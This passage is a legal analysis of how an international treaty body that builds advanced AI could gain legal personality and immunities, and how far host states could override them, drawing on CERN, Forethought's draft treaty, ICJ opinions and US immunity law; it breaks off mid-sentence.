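# Legal status, immunities and host-state powers over an international AI development body

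## What is proposed, and the layers of law that would protect it

States would create an AI development body by treaty, and it would itself build advanced artificial intelligence rather than regulate or study what companies build. No state has yet joined one. The most similar existing organizations are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, and the European Space Agency (ESA). Both run large technical facilities that the governments of the surrounding countries do not own. Lawyers call a country the host state if such an organization has its seat, laboratories or data centres there.

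An international AI development body's data centres would sit on the host country's territory but be controlled by a board made up largely of foreign governments. They would store model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so they might well be the most valuable software in the world. The host would want to know whether the law would let its police enter the data centres, its courts order the organization to hand over a copy of the weights, or its government take the machines in an emergency. The other member governments would want the same answers before paying for the machines.

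### The proposals

People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts behind that label. Chatham House, the London policy institute, discusses a body that would research AI safety and would probably not control the most capable systems. A host state would find little worth seizing in such a laboratory. The legal questions become much harder when the organization develops those systems itself.

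An early proposal of this harder kind is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which describes a treaty organization that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Member states would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computation, for which the paper suggested 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The consortium would work in a single facility, on hardware isolated from the internet, with scientists in separate compartments and subject to strict background checks. The paper also allowed for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be less secure.

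Hausenloy and colleagues wanted the site in a geopolitically neutral country and gave Singapore as an example, partly for its good relations with both the United States and China. A neutral host has less reason to seize the weights than a great power in an AI race, but it would still have police, courts and a legislature, and its government could abandon neutrality. The plan also depends on some state's criminal law, because scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements under threat of imprisonment, and an international organization ordinarily has no prisons or criminal courts of its own.

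Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes into more detail. The research organization published it on 26 January as work in progress, with a plain-English draft treaty in the appendix. The proposed body is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, and its working name in the draft is "Intelsat for AGI". Nine states would found it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Member states would need the organization's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the 2023 figure. The treaty would be interim, lasting until five years after the development of AGI or until 2045,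 whichever came sooner.

Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies would have no votes. Most matters would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes, which the nine founders together could just reach with their 67%. Forethought's summary of the proposal says major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this condition. The omission matters to the smaller founders because the condition would count each founder equally.

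Half of the organization's computing power would be on US territory and half in other founding countries. The organization would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to build the models instead of using its own staff, and it would own the resulting models. Forethought worries about the possibility that the United States "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI", and the safeguards it proposes are mostly technical. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, and every founder's leadership would have access to shutdown switches.

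The draft treaty has no article on legal personality, immunities or a headquarters agreement. International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law in the organization's own name. Without some provision for it, and for legal capacity in national law, the clause that makes the organization the owner of the models depends on a status the draft does not establish. This omission is understandable in a plain-English sketch, since states often settle such matters in separate instruments, but it creates a problem when combined with the voting rule. An organization can normally waive an immunity, which means giving it up in a particular case. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include waiver. If waiver counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could, by its own votes, allow its agents to enter the half of the data centres on its soil.

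### The organization in Shanghai

One new intergovernmental AI organization already has a signed treaty, though its purpose differs from that of the proposed development body. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, China had proposed the organization a year earlier, and no country had publicly announced that it would join until the signing. The stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

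Its functions include closer alignment of technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source software, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* adds that its purposes are exclusively civilian. Neither account lists training frontier models among its tasks. The original signatories listed in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but none of the nine founders Forethought has in mind.

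Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

A state that signs a treaty of this kind must usually also approve it domestically before it is bound. China was the first to do so, when the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had followed with a decree and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China.

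Whether the agreement is in force is less clear. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force for both the agreement and the Russian decree, but the date may apply only to the decree. The same report says Russia's foreign ministry is publishing the agreement, so the text does not appear to be secret. Neither the Chinese ministry's account of the signing nor the Standing Committee's decision mentions immunities or a headquarters agreement, the treaty in which an organization and its host fix the organization's status on the host's territory. China may not have concluded one yet, since its foreign ministry still described the organization as in preparation on 9 November, and an organization must exist before it can make a treaty.

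### Four layers of law

Chatham House argues that CERN's founding convention insulates it from political pressure to a degree that even national laboratories cannot match. The convention makes CERN an intergovernmental organization, with privileges and immunities, and provides for direct contributions from governments. The immunities do limit what a government may do to CERN from outside, but the contributions give governments influence within it. Chatham House notes that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It offers this as evidence that CERN is protected against the actions of individual states, but the suspension is also a case of member governments applying their foreign policy to the laboratory through its council.

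CERN's legal protection is spread across several documents and has four layers, each binding a different set of governments.

The first layer is the constituent treaty, the agreement between states that creates the organization and sets its purposes and organs. CERN's is the Convention, which its founders signed on 1 July 1953 and which entered into force on 29 September 1954. Article II sets out CERN's purposes, and these help determine the scope of its immunity from lawsuits. CERN is immune only in its official activities, which are its administration and the activities set out in the Convention, "in particular its Article II". This is a form of functional necessity, the principle that an organization receives the powers and immunities its purposes require and no more. The purposes clause of an AI development body's treaty could therefore affect which lawsuits the body would face. Forethought's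 organization would sell access to its models and pay profits to its members. If its treaty mentioned only safe development, a customer with a grievance could argue that sales were not an official activity and that a national court could hear the case.

The second layer is a multilateral agreement on privileges and immunities, which spells out what the constituent treaty leaves general. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) is a compact example, and most of the vocabulary of the subject appears in its first few articles:

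- Article 2 gives CERN international legal personality, and legal capacity in each participating state to make contracts, own property and take part in legal proceedings.
- Article 3 makes its grounds, buildings and premises inviolable. Inviolability is a ban on entry or search by state agents without the organization's consent, which at CERN the Director-General gives.
- Article 4 extends inviolability to the archives, meaning the organization's records and documents "in whatever form", wherever they are and whoever holds them.
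- Article 5 grants immunity from legal process, which is protection from suit or prosecution in national courts. It separately grants immunity from execution, which protects property and assets from seizure, requisition or expropriation.

Article 10 gives officials, the staff members to whom the treaty grants immunities, a narrower protection for acts in the exercise of their functions. These immunities have important exceptions. CERN's Council can waive the organization's immunity. Article 15, a security clause, preserves a state's right to take precautions for its own security whatever else the Protocol contains. A host state that wanted to enter a data centre would probably invoke this clause first.

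CERN operated without this second layer for half a century. According to the Protocol's preamble, the member states added it because CERN's activities were spreading from the Geneva site into all their territories, with more people and equipment on the move, and they wanted CERN to have equal treatment everywhere. However, the Protocol is a separate treaty that binds a member state only if that state ratifies or accedes to it, so member states can have different obligations to CERN. Twelve member states had to ratify or accede before the Protocol could enter into force.

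The third layer is the headquarters agreement. CERN has two because its site crosses the border between Switzerland and France. The Swiss agreement dates from 11 June 1955, and the French one from 13 September 1965, which the parties revised in 1972. The Swiss agreement came less than nine months after the Convention entered into force, and long before the Protocol. CERN also lists narrower texts, including leases with both countries and three-way agreements on radiation safety, the law for contractors who work across the site, and mutual help in emergencies.

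Article 22 of the Protocol governs conflicts between the second and third layers. If the Protocol conflicts with an agreement that CERN has made with a state because its headquarters, laboratories or other installations are there, the host agreement prevails. The wording does not limit this rule to host agreements that are more generous than the Protocol. If a host had negotiated a right to inspect a building on a day's notice, the general ban on entry in Article 3 of the Protocol would not cancel that right, and the other member states could not rely on the ban to keep the inspectors out.

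If an AI development body copied Article 22, its agreement with each host state would determine the legal protections where its computers are located. A country hosting half the computing power would have considerable leverage in negotiating that agreement, and in Forethought's version it would also hold a majority of votes in the body it was negotiating with. Founders who feared this could reverse the rule by stating in the constituent treaty that host agreements may add to the common protections but not reduce them.

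The fourth layer is the national statute. The first three layers are international law, which binds governments toward one another and toward the organization, but a local judge hearing a creditor's claim or a police officer with a warrant works from national law. Courts in some countries can apply a ratified treaty directly, while those in others, such as the United Kingdom, generally cannot until the legislature has enacted its terms. The United Nations *Juridical Yearbook* for 2018 has separate chapters for legislation and for treaties on the legal status of international organizations. A later statute might also strip the organization of its protection in the country's own courts while the treaty still obliged the government to provide it.

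ESA and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that inspects nuclear facilities, have corresponding instruments for the three international layers. The statutes are national and differ from state to state.

| Organization | Constituent treaty | Agreement on privileges and immunities | Agreements with hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research | Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities of CERN | Agreements with Switzerland and with France |
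| ESA | Convention for the Establishment of a European Space Agency | Annex I to the Convention | Agreements with the states that host its headquarters and establishments |
| IAEA | Statute of the IAEA | Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the IAEA | Headquarters agreement with Austria |

ESA's immunities are in an annex to its founding convention, so a state accepts them when it joins. Under the CERN and IAEA pattern, a government can become a member and put off the separate agreement on immunities, perhaps indefinitely. The annex looks safer for an organization whose members might fall out within a few years over what it had built.

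## How a treaty would make an AI developer a legal person

An organization can rely on a treaty right only if international law treats it as able to hold rights. Article 2 of the CERN Protocol settles this in one sentence, but founders have often left the point out. Jan Klabbers writes in *The Vacuum Assumption in International Organizations Law* that the treaties behind the classic unions for post, telegraphs, and weights and measures did not mention international legal personality, because the founders expected the unions to serve member governments and deal with nobody else. The United Nations Charter does not mention it either, and the consequences of leaving the question open became clear only after a request for legal advice in 1948.

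### From functions to claims

Several people working for the UN had come to harm on duty. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in The Hague whether the UN could bring an international claim against the government responsible, both for its own losses and for the victim's. The judges answered yes in the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

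1. The Charter gave the UN its own organs and tasks. It obliged members to assist the UN, gave the UN legal capacity and immunities on their territory, and provided for agreements between them and the UN.
2. The UN was already using these rights, for example by making treaties. As the International Court of Justice saw it, only "a large measure of international personality" could explain this.
3. Personality allows the UN to bring claims in defence of its rights. It does not make the UN a state, and the particular rights the UN holds depend on its purposes and functions.
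4. The UN could not do its work if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. The members must therefore have given it the capacity to claim by itself.
5. The Charter did not mention compensation for the victim. The judges implied a power to claim this as well, because people on dangerous missions have to be able to count on the UN. If they depended on their home governments for protection, they might lose their independence.

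Lawyers call the power in the last step an implied power. An organization has such a power if it is "essential to the performance of its duties", which is a stricter test than usefulness. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, but split 11 to 4 on whether it could also claim for the victim's.

The opinion cites the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities as creating rights between the UN and each signatory. This evidence is weak because, as Klabbers points out, the UN has never been a party to the convention. The conclusion doesn't depend on this example, since the UN had made other agreements.

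Klabbers also describes an older meaning of personality. When a dismissed employee called Profili sued the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, Italy's Court of Cassation treated the institute as a legal person because its member states could not interfere in its internal affairs. Personality in the 1949 sense is the capacity to act internationally and does not require this independence, so an AI development body could be a legal person even if one government controlled its votes.

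The 1949 reasoning would probably make up for the missing personality clause in Forethought's draft treaty, because it is hard to see how the organization could own models or hire companies without being a legal person. An express clause would still be better. Without one, the founders might have to argue about the organization's legal personality during another dispute.

The body's capacity to bring claims would matter most against a host state. Suppose a host's agents broke into a data centre and copied the weights, in breach of the treaty. The body could demand reparation in its own name for the damage to its property, and the host could not reply that its domestic law governed the matter. If the agents had injured an engineer, the body could also claim for that, even if the engineer was a citizen of the host state, because the judges thought nationality irrelevant to such claims.

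However, someone has to decide to bring the claim. If this were an ordinary decision in Forethought's organization, the United States could use its majority to block any claim against itself. The founders could prevent this by leaving the decision to the director or denying the accused member a vote. They would also need to agree to arbitration in advance, because no international tribunal can hear a claim against a state without that state's consent.

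### Nine members instead of fifty

A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it, so the International Court of Justice had to consider separately whether governments outside the UN must accept it as a legal person. The court held that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create an entity with "objective international personality", which non-members must also accept.

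Nine states are less than a twentieth of the UN's present membership. The opinion does not specify how many states would be enough, or rule out a small group doing the same. One could read it as applying only to a near-universal majority, in which case a nine-member body would be a legal person only for its members and for anyone else who chose to recognize it. One could also read the number as describing only the UN's circumstances, with no significance for smaller organizations. The emphasis on a vast majority fits the first reading better, and a careful drafter would plan for it.

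A non-member state can recognize the organization by dealing with it. The CERN Protocol allows CERN to make co-operation agreements with non-member states, and a government that signs one can hardly deny afterwards that CERN has the capacity to make it. An AI development body could gain recognition in the same way when it gave a non-member government access to its models. This would not help with a rival that refused all dealings. If Chinese agents stole the weights from a data centre in the United States, China could refuse to discuss the theft with an organization it did not recognize. The United States could still complain in its own name about the intrusion on its territory, which would limit the founders' loss.

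Even if the organization had objective legal personality, a non-member state would not have to keep its police out of the organization's buildings. Legal personality makes the organization capable of holding rights, but the rights themselves mostly come from treaties. If the organization wanted to store a backup of its weights in a non-member state, it would first need an agreement with that state.

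### Powers stop where the purposes stop

Unlike a state, which has general powers, an international organization has only the powers its members give it. The World Health Organization ran into this limit after its assembly of member states voted in May 1993 to ask the International Court of Justice whether a state's use of nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court declined to answer because UN specialized agencies may ask only about matters within the scope of their activities. The court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) gives the vote as 11 to 3.

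The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions. The judges accepted that these allowed the WHO to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and to take preventive measures. However, the effects would be the same whether or not the use of the weapons was legal, so the WHO did not need to know about legality to do its job. Even the last function, "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization", did not bring the question of legality within the WHO's remit.

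The judges called the underlying rule the "principle of speciality". States create an organization to promote certain common interests, and those interests set the limits of its powers. It may also have implied powers, but they have to follow from the same purposes. The WHO's assembly had followed its own procedures, but the judges said that this could not make a resolution valid if it was outside the organization's powers.

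Some of this reasoning would not apply to an AI development body outside the UN system, because the judges relied partly on the division of labour within that system, where the UN itself handles the use of force and disarmament. States also disagreed about how strictly to read an organization's tasks. According to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, some wanted to allow only the tasks spelled out in the founding treaty, plus any implied powers that were absolutely necessary.

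The principle of speciality also limits the kind of work an organization does rather than the amount. The International Court of Justice quoted an older opinion that the European Commission of the Danube could exercise its functions "to their full extent" unless its statute imposed restrictions. If a treaty gave a body the task of developing advanced AI, the principle would not stop it from training a model a hundred times larger than the founders had imagined. Founders who wanted to limit the scale of its work would have to write that limit into the treaty.

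An organization's powers can also grow through practice. Treaty interpreters consider the parties' later conduct if it shows that they agree on what the treaty means. The WHO could not use this argument because its resolution had met opposition as soon as members raised the question of legality. Nine like-minded governments could agree much more easily than the WHO's members, and their organization could gradually take on new work over several years without a treaty amendment.

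### What counts as an official activity

CERN is immune from lawsuits only for its official activities, so the clause defining its purposes helps determine who can sue it. Under the CERN Protocol, its exemptions from direct taxes and import duties are also limited to official activities. The bans on entering CERN's premises and searching its archives apply whether or not the activity is official, as does its property's immunity from seizure.

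If CERN started an unrelated business, a dissatisfied customer could sue it in a national court and win. But the customer could not have the court seize CERN's equipment to pay the judgment unless the Council waived CERN's immunity.

If an AI development body copied these articles and its treaty gave its purpose as the safe development of advanced AI, training models would clearly be an official activity. This would be less clear if the treaty gave the purpose only as research into AI safety, as it might for a laboratory of the kind Chatham House discusses. The laboratory's lawyers could say that researchers need powerful models to study. A plaintiff could reply that they can study models built by others, so training the most capable model in the world is not essential to the task.

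An implied power to sell access is more doubtful. An organization's implied powers are those essential to its duties, and whether sales are essential might depend on how the founders fund it. The body could do its work without customers if members' contributions covered its budget, but not if the treaty expected it to fund itself from revenue. *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a mixture of funding. Governments and private partners would provide most of the initial money, and the institution would earn additional income by licensing models and renting out spare computing power.

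Renting out computers could also cause a tax dispute. Under rules like CERN's, the body would import its chips free of duty as long as it used them for official activities. If it rented a third of them to drug companies, the host's customs authority could ask for the duty on that third. A commercial cloud provider that had paid duty on its own chips would also have good reason to complain.

If the body licensed a model to a company, granting the licence might be an official activity, but the company's own business would not be. A bank that used the model to refuse loans would be subject to the ordinary courts for those refusals. This would be true even if the treaty expressly made licensing one of the body's functions, because the immunity belongs to the body.

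Defensive cyber work could include protecting the body's own network, which is administration and clearly official. It could also include searching for flaws in the software of a member's hospitals, but that is a public service to the member, which a treaty on developing AI does not obviously include. Breaking into an attacker's servers abroad would be even further from the treaty's stated purpose, and the attacker's government might regard it as an act of the member states. A general clause about "all necessary measures" might not help, given what happened to the WHO's clause. If the founders want the body to defend hospitals or power grids, they should name this work in the treaty and say whose networks it covers.

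A permitted activity need not be an official one. The founders could give the body an express power to sell access and still let customers sue over the sales. Similarly, CERN may operate cars, but the CERN Protocol gives it no immunity from claims by third parties injured in accidents involving them.

### Functional necessity and its critics

These rules apply the idea of functional necessity, which is meant both to justify an organization's immunities and to limit them. Klabbers, who calls the theory functionalism, doubts that the limit works. In *The Transformation of International Organizations Law*, his EJIL: Talk! summary of an article from 2015, he complains that "almost anything" can count as part of some function or as a contribution to it.

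Klabbers explains this partly through the theory's history. Paul Reinsch, an early twentieth-century American writer, had in mind a fairly narrow group of organizations that served the common good. Frank Sayre then applied the same thinking to international police forces and to river commissions that Klabbers describes as disguised imperial outposts. After that, the theory seemed to apply wherever states cooperated. The same body of law now covers the WHO, NATO and the oil exporters' organization OPEC, whatever one thinks of their aims.

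Klabbers also objects that functionalism leaves out people who are neither members nor staff, because it describes only how member states delegate tasks to an organization and supervise it. His example is the cholera epidemic in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, which critics blamed on UN peacekeepers. The UN was immune from suit because peacekeeping is one of its functions, even though spreading disease is not. A person harmed by an AI development body's model could also be unable to sue if releasing the model were one of the body's functions.

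Nollkaemper (2015), in *Saving the Scarecrow*, agrees that functionalism serves outsiders badly, but disagrees that lawyers should abandon it. He finds it implausible that such an undeveloped idea caused all these failures, and suspects that organizations sometimes use functional arguments to protect political positions. He also notes that anyone drafting a treaty for a new organization would do a poor job without comparing the functions of existing ones. He thinks member states can use their influence to make an organization treat outsiders properly, but accepts that this alone is not enough.

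Other replies challenge Klabbers's account of functionalism. *Functionalism! Functionalism! Do I Look Like Functionalism?* (2016) argues that functionalism takes several forms, and *The Original Sin (and Salvation) of Functionalism* (2015) questions whether it is the dominant theory and whether Klabbers has its history right. Klabbers answered that functionalism is mainly a theory of how organizations ought to behave and has little to do with whether they do what their founders intended.

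The WHO case counts against the strongest version of the criticism, since the judges found a limit and applied it. But they could do so only because the WHO had asked them. An AI development body that started a new line of business would face no such test until a member objected or somebody sued. In a lawsuit, a judge in the host state might well be the first to decide whether the activity was official. Vague purposes are therefore risky for both the host and the body, because they may give the body immunity for almost anything or leave the host's courts to decide how much it has.

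### Four legal forms

Founders do not have to choose an organization like CERN. The alternatives differ mainly in who can change the rules and which law applies to the people who build the models.

| Legal form | What creates it | Law that applies to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organization | A treaty between states | The treaty and host agreements, with national law subject to the immunities |
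| EU joint undertaking | An act of the EU institutions | EU law, its founding act and national law |
| Company backed by a treaty | National company law, with a treaty between governments | National law, except where the treaty changes it |
| Organization that hires private laboratories | A treaty, plus contracts | National law for the laboratories; the treaty protects only the organization |

A joint undertaking is a body that the European Union sets up for research or technology, often with industry, under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, prefers this form for an international AI institution. It commissioned The Good Lobby to compare six models, including CERN and Imec, which is a nonprofit under national law. The institution needed to start quickly, take private money, sell products, pay competitive salaries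 and admit non-EU countries as full members. The Centre rejected the CERN model because negotiating a treaty would take too long. By contrast, EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed.

The difference in speed may be smaller than this suggests. China's AI cooperation organization had a signed treaty about a year after China proposed it, although it was still in preparation months later and does not need to build data centres. EuroHPC started quickly, but the EU's auditors reported that it had missed its recruitment target and had only 36 employees in 2023. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of specialists and too few administrators. The Centre for Future Generations thinks an AI institution could do better by avoiding the hiring restrictions EuroHPC placed on itself.

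Joint undertakings can be close to ordinary businesses in law. Article 49 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives that community's own joint undertakings legal personality but applies the rules for commercial companies by default. National courts hear their disputes unless the treaty gives the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction. An undertaking under Article 187 has a different legal basis and need not follow this pattern, so any immunities would depend on its founding act. The form would also be awkward for the UK, Switzerland and Canada, which the think tank wants as founding members, because they would be funding an institution whose legal basis the EU could amend without them.

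Another possibility is a company backed by a treaty. The usual example is Urenco, the European uranium-enrichment company, which governments supervise under a treaty. Intelsat originally also combined an agreement between governments with a commercial operation. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a looser arrangement, in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in a company. He argues that established property rights may be more reliable than a new scheme for AI.

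Bostrom's company would be subject to the law of the country where it was domiciled. He counts this as an advantage, because the government could stop the company from releasing a dangerous product. But the same government could also change the law to take control. To guard against this, he suggests public promises (preferably written into laws and treaties), data centres in several countries, and the legal devices that multinational companies use against expropriation. As a last resort, the other countries could seize the data centres on their own soil. These measures would make a takeover harder, but they would not give the company the inviolability that is supposed to keep the police out of CERN.

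### The position of contractors

Under Forethought's plan, the organization would own the models and private companies would build them. A company exists under national law, and a contract with an international organization does not usually change that. The treaty grants immunities so that the organization can work independently, and lists who receives them.

The CERN Protocol, for example, gives immunities to CERN, its officials, its Director-General and the representatives of its member states. Officials are "members of personnel" as defined in CERN's staff rules, and no article grants immunity to contractors. The 1949 opinion used "agent" to mean anyone through whom the UN acts, including people who were not on its payroll, so an AI development body could perhaps claim compensation if a government mistreated a contractor's engineer. But the opinion did not say that such people were immune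 from that government's courts.

Rules like CERN's would protect the organization's property in a contractor's office, but not the contractor's own. A server that belonged to the organization would be immune from seizure "wherever located", and the organization's documents would remain inviolable in the contractor's hands. But the building would belong to the contractor, so the police could enter it with an ordinary warrant. A court could order the company to produce its own records or stop work, and the legislature could nationalize it. The government could end up with the engineers, the training methods and the unfinished work without seizing anything the organization owned.

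The ability to build the next model may be worth more than owning an existing one. If the United States ordered its companies to stop working for the organization, the other founders would still own the model's weights but would have nobody to improve them. They might have a complaint against the United States under the treaty, but the companies would have to obey the order.

The founders could reduce the problem by hiring the contractors' engineers as the organization's own staff and having them work on its premises, which would bring them under rules like CERN's. The treaty could also extend specified immunities to contractors, but governments might well resist placing some of their largest companies partly beyond the reach of their own courts.

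## Lawsuits, and the national statutes that give immunity effect

Legal personality lets an organization sue and be sued. Immunity from legal process is meant to block most suits against the organization, but the immunity works only if national judges can apply it.

Whether a judge can apply a treaty's immunity provisions directly depends on the country's constitution. In Switzerland and the Netherlands, which lawyers call monist, judges can do this if the treaty is precise enough. The United Kingdom is dualist, so its judges need legislation first, as the House of Lords confirmed in 1989 in litigation over the failed International Tin Council. The United States is in between. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but judges apply a treaty provision directly only if they think it needs no further legislation, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas*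 (2008).

A dualist government could therefore promise an AI development body immunity in a treaty but fail to legislate, leaving its courts free to hear claims against the body. The government would be breaking the treaty, but the body would still have to defend the lawsuits.

### Immunity by executive order

In the United States, which would host half the computing power in Forethought's plan, the basic statute is the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. Congress passed it because it expected the United Nations and other new organizations to set up headquarters in the country.

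The U.S. statute on immunities for international organizations is in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. An organization qualifies if the United States participates in it under a treaty or an act of Congress and the President has designated it by executive order. It can then make contracts, own property and sue, and it receives a set of immunities. The designated organizations include ESA, the IAEA and ITER, the international fusion project in France, but not CERN.

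The President can withhold or limit any of these immunities in light of the organization's functions, at the start or later. The President can also revoke the designation at any time, for abuse of the immunities or "for any other reason". The Act does not require notice, a hearing or a vote in Congress.

Past presidents seem to have used revocation mainly for administrative upkeep. Most of the eleven revocations listed in the U.S. Code involve bodies that had closed or had a successor, such as the International Refugee Organization and the Organization of African Unity. Limits on immunity are a better guide to what an AI development body might face. President Nixon gave Intelsat, the organization on which Forethought modelled its proposal, only some of the privileges when he designated it in 1973, and President Reagan did the same with INTERPOL in 1983.

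If the body relied only on the 1945 Act, the President alone could revoke its immunity in US courts. The other founders could avoid this by putting the immunities in the treaty, in terms that US judges would apply directly, or by asking Congress to pass a separate law, because the President can revoke only the privileges that the Act itself provides.

The Act covers organizations in which the United States "participates", so if the country withdrew, a body that kept its data centres there might no longer qualify. Congress has sometimes passed special laws for bodies outside the usual rules, as it did in 2010 for two international offices in Bosnia and Kosovo.

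### The end of absolute immunity

Under the Act, a designated organization has "the same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. The U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations* still contained this wording on 22 July 2026, but the wording's effect has changed a great deal since 1945.

In 1945 American courts rarely heard cases against foreign governments. In 1952 the State Department adopted a narrower theory, under which a foreign government is immune for its sovereign acts but not for its commercial ones. Congress wrote this theory into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in 1976. Courts then disagreed about whether international organizations had the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945 or the narrower immunity that those governments have now.

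In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the immunity U.S. statute gives international organizations is the version foreign governments have today. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is a development bank in Washington that finances private businesses in poorer countries. In 2008 it lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, on condition that the borrower follow an environmental plan. An internal audit found that the borrower had not complied and that the IFC had supervised it inadequately. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington over the pollution.

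The justices ruled against the IFC by 7 to 1, for several reasons:

- Congress normally uses words like "same as" to keep two groups equal over time. For example, a civil rights law of 1866 gave all citizens the same right to make contracts as white citizens.
- Other parts of the 1945 Act use fixed terms. Property is simply "immune from search", whatever the rule for foreign governments.
- When a statute refers to a general body of law, courts usually read it as including later changes to that law.
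- The State Department had taken this view since shortly after the 1976 Act.

The IFC objected that a court in one member country could now second-guess decisions that all the members had made together. It also warned that development banks work by lending money, so almost everything they do might count as commercial. Chief Justice Roberts called these concerns "inflated". He wrote that the 1945 Act only sets default rules and that an organization's charter can give it more immunity, as the International Monetary Fund's does. The IFC's charter does not give it absolute immunity.

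Justice Breyer dissented because he thought the statute's words alone could not settle the question and the court should look at what Congress was trying to achieve. In 1945 the United States had just joined several organizations whose founding agreements required broad immunity, and Congress wanted to keep those commitments. Breyer's reading would have protected an AI development body that behaved like a business. Under the majority's reading, such a body needs to negotiate its protection in advance.

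The villagers still lost in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), when the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case because of a further condition in the 1976 Act. A lawsuit must be "based upon" commercial activity or a related act with a specified link to the United States. Judges apply this test by identifying the core of the complaint, or its "gravamen". In an earlier case, a traveller bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured on the railway in Austria. The Supreme Court placed the core of that case in Austria because nothing was wrong with the sale itself.

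The D.C. Circuit reasoned the same way about the loan. The IFC had made its decisions in Washington, but those decisions would not have been wrongful without the plant's operation and the injuries in India. The plaintiffs asked the judges to consider only the IFC's own conduct and ignore the company that ran the plant. The judges refused, although they added that an organization can be sued even if it did not commit the last harmful act. After six years of litigation, no court had decided whether the IFC was negligent.

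### Selling model access from US soil

Suppose an AI development body has a presidential designation but no wider immunity in its treaty, and it sells access to its models from a data centre in Virginia. A US court would first ask whether the sales are commercial activity. Under the 1976 Act, judges must consider the nature of an activity and disregard its purpose, so arguing that the sales paid for safety research would not help the body.

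In *Intel Corporation and Dell Inc. v. Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation* (2006), the Federal Circuit applied this test to Australia's national science agency, which held a US patent on wireless networking. The agency had offered licences to American computer companies, with a 50% discount for those that signed within 90 days. When several of the companies sued, the agency argued that it was immune because the negotiations had not produced a contract. The court disagreed because any private patent owner can offer licences and threaten to sue. Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, so the body's sales would almost certainly be commercial too.

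ESA claimed absolute immunity and lost in the Third Circuit's *OSS Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency* (2010). A New Jersey software company had accused the agency of passing the company's programs to third parties and failing to pay for some of them. The court reasoned that Germany could not have claimed immunity if it had signed the same contracts, and it saw "no compelling reason" to treat a group of states better. Otherwise, the court warned, governments might use international organizations to escape their obligations.

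The Third Circuit reached this result even though ESA's convention has its own article on immunity. The United States is not a member of ESA, and the judges decided ESA's immunity under the 1945 Act. The wider immunity that Roberts invited organizations to put in their charters may therefore be of little use in a country that is not a party to them.

For the AI development body, much would depend on who was suing:

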